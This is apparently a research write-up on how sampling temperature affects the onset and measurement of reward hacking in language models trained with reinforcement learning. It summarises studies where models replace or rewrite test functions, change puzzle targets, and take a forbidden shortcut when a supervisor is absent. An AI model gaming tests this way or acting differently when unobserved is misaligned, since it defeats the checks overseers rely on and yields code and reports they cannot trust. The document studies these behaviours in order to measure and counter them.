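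Training used GRPO for 200 steps, with 256 rollouts per step and 16 per problem. Before training, only 0.09% of responses hacked the reward or attempted to. In every run without a countermeasure, hacks outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, the models hacked the reward in 79% of attempts at test problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function.

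The write-up doesn't include the rollout temperature. The training code is a modified version of verl, whose recommended temperature is 1.0, but these runs may have used a different value.

The discovery formula suggests that finding the loophole accounted for little of the delay. At a rate of 0.09%, 256 rollouts would contain a hack or an attempt about once every four steps, or about 18 times by step 80. Some attempts don't earn a reward, so rewarded hacks would be less frequent, but the model probably still produced several long before hacking became common. Most of the delay probably came from the slow early stage of reinforcement. If so, raising the temperature to find the first hack sooner would make hacking common only a few steps earlier.

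Lowering the temperature could matter more. Suppose the 0.09% rate was measured at T = 1 and the hack depended on a single token with one strong alternative. At T = 0.6 the rate would fall to about 0.0008%, and only 35% of runs would contain at least one attempt in 200 steps. These are predictions from the toy calculation, and a real hack may not depend so heavily on one token.

The experiments also show that an exploit can become more likely even when it isn't what earns the reward. If a correct solution also replaces the test function, GRPO reinforces the whole response, including the tampering. Wong and colleagues removed every actual hack from the updates, using perfect knowledge of which rollouts were hacks. Attempts to replace the function still became more common, and the final hacking rate was 0.9%, compared with about 0% when they penalized hacks. Estimates of exploit discovery should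 therefore count tampering in correct solutions as well as successful hacks.

### More rollouts, and other changes to the training recipe

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used the same loophole in most of its 325 training runs. It defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the rollouts hacked. It also counted failed attempts, and correct solutions with a harmful test function, as hacks. All the runs used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p threshold of 0.95. They show that models can find this loophole with fairly conservative sampling, probably because it doesn't depend on a token that top-p sampling would always discard. Because the temperature was the same in every run, they don't measure its effect.

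The study's closest substitute for a temperature test was raising the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32 or 64. More rollouts could make hacking start earlier, which Deng and colleagues attribute to a greater chance of finding and reinforcing rare hacks. The formula supports the direction of the effect. But each step used the same number of problems, so a run with 64 rollouts per problem generated four times as many rollouts per step as a run with 16. Hacking that starts at an earlier step therefore doesn't necessarily start after fewer total rollouts.

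Sampling more rollouts gives the model more chances to produce behaviour it already produces, whereas raising the temperature changes how likely each behaviour is. Quadrupling the rollouts quadruples the expected number of times each exploit appears, whether it is common or rare. Raising the temperature increases the frequency of the rarest exploits by the largest factor.

Initial hacking rates predicted onset poorly. In one comparison, the policy with the higher rate took longer to reach 50% hacking. The learning rate seems to have mattered a great deal. For runs with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the usual 7 × 10⁻⁵, both methods of predicting onset had an error of exactly zero. This is probably because none of these runs reached 50% hacking, and Deng and colleagues recorded the final training step as the onset for any run that didn't. The sampling settings were the same, so slower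 reinforcement could have kept hacking from becoming dominant even if the model found the loophole just as often.

### When the model finds the shortcut first

Discovery matters less when the exploit is an obvious thing to try. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studied this with text versions of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles. In some of them, the observed reward that trains the agent differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted.

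One study used GRPO with groups of four to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. In the Boat Race puzzle, the agent should drive laps around a track, and it receives observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models learned to step back and forth over one arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden reward near zero.

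In the Absent Supervisor puzzle, a short route crosses a forbidden area, and the observed reward includes a penalty only when a supervisor is present. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. Before training, all the models scored near the bottom on both puzzles, and there was no comparable gap between the two rewards.

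Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration. They say the models are competent enough to find a rewarding shortcut at once and settle on it before trying the safe strategy. They tested several remedies:

- A prompt told the model to value information and consider unexplored areas. In Absent Supervisor, the model explored more at first but converged on the same shortcut once it found it.
- Showing the model its last 10 steps instead of its last two made no difference.
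- GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual actions, led to the same shortcut.
- An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 left the exploits unchanged. At 0.1, the model's output became incoherent and its reward fluctuated at large negative values.

The failure of the entropy bonus makes sense if the safe strategy requires many coordinated moves. If it took eight unusual moves in a row and each had a 20% chance, fewer than three in a million attempts would contain all eight. Making individual tokens more random, whether with an entropy bonus or a higher rollout temperature, is an inefficient way to find such a strategy. The published settings include a validation temperature of 0.4 but no rollout temperature, so these experiments don't test temperature directly.

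The exploration explanation is also incomplete, because finding the safe strategy would help only if it earned a higher observed reward. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more than the safe route. A group containing both would therefore give the safe route a negative advantage, and more exploration could even speed up learning of the shortcut. The 14-billion-parameter model had little left to gain, since its observed reward of 40 was already close to the estimated maximum.

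Boat Race is a slightly more plausible case for exploration. A much larger model that drove laps without any training had a hidden reward of 48 and an observed reward of 24, compared with an observed reward of 22 for the back-and-forth exploit. GRPO could still favour laps if it compared the two behaviours directly, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, but random variation between attempts could easily hide a two-point advantage.

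### When every rollout can move towards the exploit

Some faulty rewards don't require the model to discover a separate trick. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems. They rewarded the model's own certainty, measured in four ways, without running its code. They compared rollout temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, with 16 rollouts per problem.

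Accuracy improved early in training and then declined at all three temperatures, as the model learned to write short, confident answers. The table gives its LiveCodeBench accuracy, in percent, at the lowest and highest temperatures.

| Certainty measure used as the reward | Peak, T = 0.8 | Final, T = 0.8 | Peak, T = 1.2 | Final, T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a uniform distribution | 15.1 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 11.0 |
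| Low token entropy | 15.9 | 12.8 | 15.2 | 11.7 |
| High probability of the text written | 15.2 | 12.9 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 15.6 | 13.4 | 15.6 | 11.8 |

In the runs at T = 1.0, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100. Three of these runs continued for longer and ended with average responses near the 8,192-token limit and entropy close to zero, so runs could fail with long responses as well as short ones.

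Final accuracy was lower at a temperature of 1.2 than at 0.8 for all four measures, by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points. The runs may have ended at different steps, so these gaps don't establish that higher temperatures are worse, but they make it hard to justify the paper's recommendation to use a high temperature with such rewards. Temperature could not prevent the collapse here because ordinary differences in certainty were enough to guide training towards it, without any rollout having to contain a rare exploit first.

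By contrast, the same model kept writing responses of about 5,300 tokens when GRPO training rewarded it for passing real tests, so the faulty reward explains the collapse better than the sampling does. These runs measured accuracy and response length, not test hacking, so they are only indirect evidence about coding exploits.

### Exploration can also find honest solutions

One proposed defence is to explore less, so that the model is less likely to stumble on unintended behaviour. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* includes this idea and credits it to Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety. The toy calculation supports it when the exploit is much rarer than an honest solution. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 makes a decisive token with a probability of 0.01% about 460 times rarer, but one with a probability of 5% only about seven times rarer.

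But lowering the temperature suppresses unlikely outputs, whether they are exploits or honest solutions. If the exploit has a probability of 5% and the honest solution 0.01%, a lower temperature suppresses the honest solution far more. This could easily happen on hard problems, where rewriting a test takes a few lines and solving the problem takes a long argument. A low temperature would then remove the honest successes that might have competed with the exploit.

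Two sets of experiments suggest that such competition matters. Prime Intellect secretly rewarded a model for using the word "silver" and varied how it scored an openly stated writing task. Use of the word spread most slowly when the model could still improve at the open task. When the open reward was the average score over seven achievable requirements, it took 77 steps for half the responses to contain "silver". It took 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every requirement to earn the open reward, which it almost never did, and 47 when the only requirement was the easiest one, which it satisfied from the start.

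In Deng and colleagues' experiments, hacking began earlier when easy problems came first than it did with many other orders. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until later, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with hacks. They also used a simulator to help design four problem orders, with which hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four simpler orders. Accuracy on honest solutions before hacking began was slightly higher too, so hacking can be delayed without the model learning less.

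*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared rollout temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Lower temperatures gave steadier entropy but worse performance on code, while higher ones risked an uncontrolled rise in entropy. A developer who lowers the temperature to avoid exploits might therefore lose some real improvement in coding without knowing whether the model could have found any exploit.

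### The missing experiment

A short literature search found no experiment that varies the rollout temperature in an exploitable coding task and measures how often the model hacks. *Nemotron-Cascade* varied the temperature but compared only performance and stability. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of training models to write code in the programming language Q, used temperatures of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 with rewards from test cases. It was designed to compare task success and training stability, not hacking.

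Until someone runs that experiment, any claim that a particular rollout temperature causes or prevents hacking depends on calculation and indirect evidence. The case for an effect is strongest when the exploit is so rare that sampling at a low temperature might never produce it during the run. It is weakest when exploits already appear every few steps, as they probably did in Wong and colleagues' environment, or when the reward favours the exploit from the start.

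Random variation makes the effect hard to measure. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes 10 times and used five runs of each to predict the median onset in the other five. The average error was 24%, and for one recipe it was 45%. With five runs at each temperature, a 25% difference in median onset could easily be due to chance.

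## Choosing the temperature at which to measure a hacking rate

No single evaluation temperature suits every purpose, so the choice should follow from what the experimenter wants to know.

| Question | Sampling settings | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| How often will users meet a hack? | Those of the deployed product, including its prompts | One or a few, on many tasks |
| How does the model behave under training conditions? | Those of the training rollouts, including the prompt | As many as in a training group |
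| What does the model do by default? | Greedy decoding | One |
| Can the model produce a certain hack at all? | A temperature of 1 or slightly higher, with no top-p threshold | Hundreds or thousands |

An estimate of the hacking rate in deployment should also reproduce any steps the product applies after sampling. Suppose each attempt at a coding task has a 10% chance of being a hack that passes the tests, a 20% chance of being an honest solution and a 70% chance of failing. A user who takes the first attempt would get a hack on 10% of tasks, but a product that generates up to eight attempts and submits the first one that passes would submit a hack on 31%.

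The prompt can matter more than the temperature. In one experiment, Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence describing a loophole in the tests to the training prompt. Two models then hacked at rates near 100% during training, but almost never when the sentence was missing at test time. Measurements under training and deployment conditions would both be correct, but would give opposite impressions of the same model.

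Some evaluations mix settings for practical reasons. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools, sampled most models at a temperature of 0.7 but left four OpenAI reasoning models at the provider's default. The default is a good choice for predicting what ordinary users will see, but 0.7 is only if they use it too.

### When a hack depends on one choice

Suppose a hack depends on a single choice between two tokens, and the model picks the hacking token with probability h at T = 1. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds of the hack to the power 1/T:

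odds of the hack at T = (h / (1 − h))^(1/T)

| Hack probability at T = 1 | Greedy decoding | T = 0.6 | T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.003 |

A low evaluation temperature overstates the rate of common hacks and understates the rate of rare ones. With more than two options, lowering the temperature can make a hack more likely even if its probability is below one half, as long as it is the most likely option. If the hacking token has a probability of 0.4 at T = 1 and three honest tokens have 0.2 each, the hack's probability rises to 0.51 at T = 0.6 and to 1 under greedy decoding.

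A published hacking rate is an average over tasks, so the effect of temperature on it depends on how the hacks are distributed across tasks. Suppose two models both hack in 30% of attempts at T = 1. If the first has a 30% chance of hacking on every task, greedy decoding would reduce its rate to zero. If the second always hacks on 30% of the tasks and never on the others, its rate would be 30% at any temperature. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by sampling each task several times.

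Two studies of other unwanted behaviour found that models looked better at low temperatures. *DeepGuard* (2026), which trains models to write secure code, reports that lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 raised the rate of code that was both correct and secure by 11.77%. The paper attributes this to the many vulnerable continuations among the model's less likely outputs, and evaluates at 0.1. That makes sense for users who also sample at 0.1, but it would understate how often users sampling at 0.8 get vulnerable code.

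*Alignment Quality Index (AQI)* (2025) tested one fixed model at three temperatures, and a judge's score for its alignment fell from 0.83 at temperature 0.2 to 0.69 at 0.7 and 0.50 at 1.0. Part of that fall might come from less coherent text, which a judge could also mark down. The fall is also consistent with the unwanted output usually being the less likely one, because a higher temperature makes less likely outputs more common. In a model that training has pushed into hacking, the hack is often the likelier output, so a lower temperature should raise the measured hacking rate.

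### Why whole responses can behave differently

Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution over each next token separately. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that this is different from sharpening the distribution over whole responses, although people often assume the two are the same.

Suppose a model starts a hack with probability 0.4 and always finishes it the same way. With probability 0.6 it starts an honest attempt and then picks one of three equally likely methods. The hack is the most likely complete response, at 40% compared with 20% for each honest one, but greedy decoding produces an honest attempt because an honest opening is more likely than a hacking one. Sampling at T = 0.5, which squares and rescales the probabilities at each step, lowers the hacking rate from 40% to 31%. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of complete responses would instead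 raise it to 57%.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with a similar gap. Sampling at a temperature of 1/2 puts 30.8% of the probability on responses that begin with a token whose continuations are uncertain, whereas squaring the probabilities of whole responses puts 21.3% there. Greedy decoding is thus an imperfect guide to a model's most likely behaviour. Sampling from the sharpened distribution over whole responses is difficult too, since *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found existing methods inaccurate with realistic amounts of compute. It is simpler to draw many responses at T = 1 and count how often each kind of behaviour occurs to find the most common.

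Greedy decoding can also make a fairly rare hack appear in every attempt. If a hack takes four choices in a row and the model makes each one with a probability of 60% at T = 1, 13% of attempts at that temperature contain the hack. The rate rises to 19% at T = 0.6 and to 100% under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely option.

In long agent runs, an early choice can affect later behavior. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had AI agents play a series of games and kept the earlier games in their context. The agents often needed several games to discover a hack, but after their first hack they almost always hacked again.

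Suppose an agent that hasn't hacked yet has a 5% chance of starting in each game and then never stops. Over a run of ten games, it would hack in 24% of them on average. If sampling at T = 0.6 reduced that 5% chance to 0.7%, the average share of games hacked would drop from 24% to 4%, and the share of runs with at least one hack would drop from 40% to 7%. Both figures are useful, but a reader needs to know whether the rate counts games or runs.

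### What Countdown-Code found

In Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzle, Countdown-Code, the model can edit both its solution and the test. The puzzle is a good place to check these predictions because a program can identify every hack exactly.

Of eight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack when trained with GRPO alone. The other six got better at the puzzle itself.

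They then fine-tuned the resistant models on solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They kept only the solutions that earned the proxy reward, 15,599 of about 16,000. Developers often use this filter, but it can't catch hacks, because hacks earn the proxy reward too. About 1.2% of the kept solutions, roughly 190, were hacks.

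The fine-tuned models still hacked in almost no attempts when GRPO began. During GRPO, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90%. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Comparing models with and without fine-tuning doesn't separate the effect of the 190 hacks from that of the 15,400 honest examples.

Raising the share of hacks to 5% made the smaller models hack reliably as well. But Khalifa and colleagues raised the share by removing honest examples, which left fewer than 4,000 examples in total. The smaller models were therefore also trained on fewer honest solutions.

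The comparison of greedy decoding with sampling at T = 1 covered two of the hacking models, a 7-billion-parameter model that had gone through the fine-tuning and a 3-billion-parameter model that had not.

| Model | Evaluation temperature | Hacking rate (%) | Hacks that rewrote the test file (%) | Hacks that changed the target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 96.3 | 100 | 0 |
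| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1 | 85.0 | 99.96 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0 | 60.7 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 | 60.0 | 0 | 100 |

The paper doesn't give the number of attempts behind these rates, but the smallest percentages imply a minimum. At T = 1, 0.04% of the larger model's hacks changed the target and 0.06% changed the input numbers. Allowing for rounding, both figures are possible only with at least about 4,600 hacks, which means at least about 5,400 attempts. Eight attempts at each of the 1,000 validation problems would be consistent with this.

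If the 8,000 attempts were independent, the standard errors would be 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points for the larger model and about 0.5 for the smaller one. But attempts at the same problem tend to be similar, and eight greedy attempts are nearly identical. A more cautious calculation counts each problem once, which gives standard errors of 0.6 and 1.1 points for the larger model and 1.5 for both of the smaller model's rates.

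The larger model's drop of 11.3 points is almost nine times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The smaller model's drop of 0.7 points is about a third of its standard error, which is no evidence of an effect. These calculations don't cover variation between training runs.

Khalifa and colleagues attribute the contrast to mode collapse, suggesting that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning makes a model produce the same form of response every time, while reinforcement learning alone leaves a more natural spread. But a fully collapsed model would behave almost identically under greedy decoding and at T = 1, and the fine-tuned model is the one whose hacking rate changed between the two. Its uniform exploits don't support the explanation either, because both models used one type of exploit in nearly all their hacks.

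Treating each response as a single choice between behaviours explains the larger model's result without any collapse. If hacking was the most likely behaviour on 96.3% of the problems, the model would hack on all of those under greedy decoding, but would sometimes pick another behaviour when sampled at T = 1. If the hack probability at T = 1 averaged 88% on those problems and was zero on the rest, the overall rate would be 85%.

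The smaller model can't have had the same 60% chance of hacking on every problem, because greedy decoding would then have pushed its rate towards 100%. It may have hacked almost always on some problems and almost never on others. In the published example, it changes the target only after several failed attempts at a solution, so the problems it couldn't solve may account for most of the 60%. Alternatively, greedy decoding may have raised the rate on some problems and lowered it on others by about the same amount.

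Broken output could also explain part of the larger model's drop. The main text doesn't specify the denominator of the hacking rate, but a footnote to these results gives it as the entire dataset, which includes attempts that fail the tests. If sampling at T = 1 introduced a fatal error into about 12% of the larger model's hacks, its rate would fall from 96.3% to 85% even if it tried to hack just as often.

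Counting hacks, honest solutions and failures separately for each problem at T = 1 could distinguish these explanations. If the single-choice explanation is right, the greedy response should usually match the most common behaviour on each problem, and the hacking rate at T = 0.6 should be about 93%, assuming that the hack probability is similar across the problems where the model hacks. Either way, the comparison can't show that fine-tuning caused the difference, because the two models also differ in size and training method. Khalifa and colleagues updated all the weights of the smaller model but used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the larger one.

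The list of training settings includes eight rollouts per problem and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ but no rollout temperature, so it is unclear whether the larger model's hacking rate rose further after its training peak. The rate peaked at 80–90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation, which used greedy decoding. If the training curve came from sampling at T = 1, the comparable final rate is 85.0%, and the apparent increase comes from the switch to greedy decoding.

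### Gaps between training and evaluation

Researchers often sample during training and decode greedily afterwards. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) generates its training rollouts at a temperature of 1.0 with no top-p cut-off, then evaluates on held-out tasks with one greedy attempt each. If a hack depends on one choice between two tokens, a model that hacks in 40% of rollouts on every task would never hack under greedy decoding, while one that hacks in 60% would hack on every task. Evaluating the final checkpoint on the same tasks with both settings would show how much of any gap between the training and evaluation rates comes from decoding.

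A gap between training and evaluation scores isn't by itself evidence of hacking. In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO. Its training accuracy exceeded its evaluation accuracy by an average of 6.47 percentage points across six checkpoints. The researchers call this gap severe reward hacking and report that their method halves it.

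Their detailed results point to other causes. Before any training, accuracy was 44.5% on the training problems and 31.2% in the evaluation, a 13-point gap that reward hacking cannot have caused. At the last checkpoint, the same weights scored 58.4% or 66.2% in the evaluation, depending on how the software split the model across processors. The split should make no mathematical difference, but it changes the order of the calculations and therefore the rounding.

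A difference in decoding temperature could also account for a gap of this size. In a separate test, the GRPO model scored 73.8% at T = 1.0, the temperature of its training rollouts, and 66.8% at T = 0.1. Training at the first temperature and evaluating at the second would by itself produce a seven-point gap. The study's gap could also reflect ordinary overfitting or a difference in difficulty between the two sets of problems. To support a claim of hacking, the study would need to show that some rewarded answers didn't solve their problems.

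Zhou, Meng and colleagues handle temperature carefully in their main results, testing every model at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. They found that temperature had a large effect on accuracy, which grew as training went on, so they chose to test across this range.

Greedy decoding doesn't remove all randomness in practice. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeatedly gave models the same harmful requests and recorded whether they refused. The average rate at which decisions flipped between runs was 19.4% at T = 1.0 and 7.8% at T = 0. Rounding differences are a likely cause of the flips at T = 0, because they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. The study estimates that a single sample misclassifies 7.6% of prompts and recommends at least ten samples per prompt.

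Greedy decoding can also stop an agent from finishing its task. *Scrouting* (NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to explore a code repository and name the files that a bug fix would need to change. On 450 held-out tasks, the model's average success rate was 11.0% with greedy decoding and 30.6% at a temperature of 0.9. Sampling was 2.65 times as successful after an adjustment for runs lost to technical timeouts.

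The completed reports were slightly worse with sampling, naming 42.6% of the right files on average, compared with 51.7% under greedy decoding. But the model submitted a report on 71.8% of tasks instead of 21.3%, which more than made up for the lower quality.

Differences in completion rate could distort a hacking rate in the same way. Suppose an agent hacks in 20% of the runs it completes under either setting. With these completion rates, it would hack in 14% of all runs at a temperature of 0.9 and in only 4% under greedy decoding. The second rate would be lower because the agent completed fewer runs, so the share of completed runs should be reported with the hacking rate.

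### How many samples a rare hack needs

An experimenter needs about 3/p independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a hack that occurs with probability p per attempt. A hack that depends on one choice and has a probability of 0.1% at T = 1 therefore takes about 3,000 attempts at that temperature, about 299,000 at T = 0.6, and about 950 at T = 1.2. This makes a moderately high temperature useful for finding out whether a hack exists. However, the rate measured there doesn't apply to users who sample at a lower temperature, and very high temperatures break the code that a hack needs to work.

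Small evaluations can easily miss hacks that matter. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* used 40 task instances per model in its main setting and gave exact 95% confidence intervals. Such an interval runs from 0% to 8.8% if a model hacks in none of 40 attempts, and from about 3% to 24% if it hacks in four.

Measuring a rare hacking rate precisely takes many more attempts than seeing one hack. With n attempts and a hacking rate of p, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 hacks, or 100/p attempts. *SCARCE* (2026), a method for estimating rare failures, accordingly estimates that measuring a probability of one in 100,000 takes around ten million runs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes the same problem in OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a behaviour occurs on realistic prompts but becomes imprecise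 when the behaviour is very rare.

Breaking a rare event into less rare steps can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate its probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that scores samples by how close they come to the event and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each score level from the one before. If a tenth of the samples at each level reach the next, six levels give an estimate of one in a million, and each level needs far fewer than a million samples. The method requires a score that is higher for near misses, and there may be no such score for accidental exploits like those that EleutherAI's importance sampling missed.

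Extrapolation is another option. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates each test query's probability of producing the behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set of queries. The forecast depends on real queries resembling the test queries, so it can't predict a hack that only a new kind of task would allow.

False alarms also matter more when hacks are rare. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* checked 400 submissions that its detector had labelled as hacks, and all 400 were hacks, which is strong evidence for the detector in those experiments. But if one attempt in 10,000 is a hack, a detector that wrongly flags one honest attempt in 1,000 produces about ten false alarms for every real hack. When hacks are that rare, someone should read every flagged attempt.

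### Estimating the any-of-k rate

The any-of-k hacking rate is the share of tasks with at least one hack in k attempts. It suits questions about whether a model can find a hack at all, and products that let users retry. A good way to estimate it is to make n attempts per task, with n larger than k, and calculate how often a random selection of k of them would include a hack. This is better than making exactly k attempts, which gives only a noisy yes or no for each task.

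If c of the n attempts at a task are hacks, the estimate for that task is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those selections that contain no hack. The any-of-k rate is the average of this estimate over all tasks. The formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which uses it for pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For hacking rates, one simply counts hacks instead of correct solutions.

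With 2 hacks in 20 attempts, the estimator from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* gives 65% for k = 8. Calculating 1 − 0.9^8 from the observed rate of 10% gives 57%, but this method underestimates on average. If the true hack probability on a task is 10%, the true chance of at least one hack in 8 attempts is 57%. Across samples of 20 attempts, the paper's estimator averages exactly the true 57%, while the calculation from the observed rate averages only about 51%.

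Applying the shortcut to a rate pooled over all tasks usually causes a larger error in the other direction. If a model always hacks on one task in ten and never on the others, its pooled rate is 10% and the shortcut again gives 57%. The correct any-of-8 rate is 10%, because more attempts don't produce hacks on the other tasks.

The numbers C(n, k) get very large as n grows, so direct calculation can fail. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for code that describes hardware, includes a function that avoids computing them. It multiplies the terms 1 − k/i for every i from n − c + 1 to n and subtracts the product from 1. In the example this is 1 − (1 − 8/19)(1 − 8/20), or 65% again. If fewer than k attempts are free of hacks, every selection of k attempts includes a hack, so the function returns 1.

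Any-of-k rates are meaningful only when reported with k and the temperature. For a hack that depends on one choice and has a 5% probability at T = 1, the any-of-8 rate is 34% at T = 1 and 6% at T = 0.6. Under greedy decoding, it would be zero for any k, apart from occasional rounding effects.

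## Comparing hacking rates and reporting the settings

Changing only the temperature can change which of two models appears to hack more. Suppose that at T = 1, model A has a 40% chance of hacking on every task, while model B has a 90% chance on a third of the tasks and never hacks on the rest. If each hack depends on one choice between two tokens, the rates are as follows.

| Evaluation setting | Model A | Model B |
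|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 33% |
| T = 0.6 | 34% | 32% |
| T = 1 | 40% | 30% |
| T = 1.2 | 42% | 29% |
| At least one hack in ten attempts, T = 1 | 99% | 33% |

Model A hacks more than the other model at T = 1, but its measured hacking rate under greedy decoding is zero. The two models' rates are equal at a temperature of about 0.56, so an evaluator sampling at 0.5 and one sampling at 0.6 would disagree about which model hacks more.

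All of these rates are correct. Someone who takes one answer at T = 1 will get more hacks from model A. Model B's hacks are easier to avoid because they occur on particular tasks. A developer could find those tasks by sampling every task several times, and then fix them.

No single factor can correct published hacking rates for temperature. In Countdown-Code, switching from greedy decoding to T = 1 lowered one model's rate by 11 points and the other's by less than one, although the same model still had the higher rate. Comparing two models at a given temperature therefore requires measuring both at that temperature.

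### How a countermeasure can change the effective temperature

Researchers usually test a countermeasure by training one model with it and one without, then sampling both at the same temperature. This shows whether the hacking rate fell, but it can mislead them about why, because a countermeasure that also lowers entropy has an effect like that of lowering the temperature.

In the simplest case, training multiplies every logit by 1.5 and changes nothing else. Sampling the new model at T = 1 is then the same as sampling the old one at T = 0.67. If hacking depends on a single choice between two tokens, and the old model hacked in 30% of attempts on every task at T = 1, the new model hacks in 22%. The countermeasure seems to have prevented about a quarter of the hacks, although the model still ranks every token in the same order. If the old rate had been 70%, the new one would be 78%, and the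 same change would look harmful.

Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, describe this problem in measurements of accuracy. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on worked solutions, adding an entropy penalty (the opposite of an entropy bonus) to the usual loss. They tested the models under greedy decoding and at T = 0.8 with no top-p threshold. The table gives the accuracy gain from the best penalty strength.

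| Benchmark | Gain under greedy decoding (points) | Gain at T = 0.8 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 9.0 | 19.0 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 4.4 | 10.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5.2 | 9.8 |

The gains are about twice as large with sampling as with greedy decoding. Dhanakshirur and colleagues expected this, because the penalty should take probability away from wrong answers, and greedy decoding ignores most of that probability. But they point out that sampling a sharper model at temperature 0.8 is much like sampling the original at a lower temperature, so the larger gains could also come from sharpening alone. This is one reason their main results use greedy decoding, where dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which token is chosen.

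The GSM8K scores suggest how much the confound could matter. Without the penalty, the model scored 10.9 points lower at T = 0.8 than under greedy decoding. With the strongest penalty, it scored only 0.9 points lower. About 10 of the 19 points gained at T = 0.8 therefore came from narrowing this gap, which sharpening alone might have done. The other nine points were also gained under greedy decoding, so a lower effective temperature can't explain them. Testing the unpenalised model at several lower temperatures would have shown how much of the gap sharpening closes.

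Greedy decoding is less suitable for comparing hacking rates. If a countermeasure cut model A's chance of hacking from 40% to 5% on every task, the greedy rate would be zero both before and after, so it would not show this large improvement.

The confound is hard to avoid in reinforcement learning because entropy usually changes during training anyway. If the two models were also trained with different clipping limits or entropy bonuses, those settings could make their entropies differ regardless of the countermeasure.

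### Comparing models at equal entropy

One way to check for this confound is to compare the models at temperatures that give them equal entropy. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this check in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, sampling both at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

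Training had also lowered entropy, so the trained models might have solved fewer problems because their attempts were less varied. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature to 0.9, where its entropy matched that of the base model at 0.6. Given many attempts, the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model, so lower entropy could explain only part of the difference.

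The same design works for hacking rates:

1. Sample the baseline model at a reference temperature, such as the one users will get, and measure its temperature-adjusted entropy.
2. Sample the model trained with the countermeasure at several temperatures, measure the same quantity each time, and interpolate to find the temperature at which it matches the baseline.
3. Draw new responses at that temperature and count the hacks.

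The second step requires sampling new responses at every temperature, because the model produces different text at higher temperatures and rescaling the logits along old responses would miss this. In the example where training multiplied every logit by 1.5, the matching temperature is 1.5 and the hacking rate returns to 30%, which shows that the countermeasure only sharpened the model. If training had made the hack itself less attractive, the rate would stay below 30% after matching.

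Matching entropy can also mislead, because entropy is averaged over thousands of tokens and a hack may depend on only a few. Suppose the countermeasure makes the model more certain about ordinary code but doesn't change its 30% chance of hacking. If matching again requires a temperature of 1.5, the hacking rate rises to 36%, which wrongly suggests that the countermeasure increased hacking.

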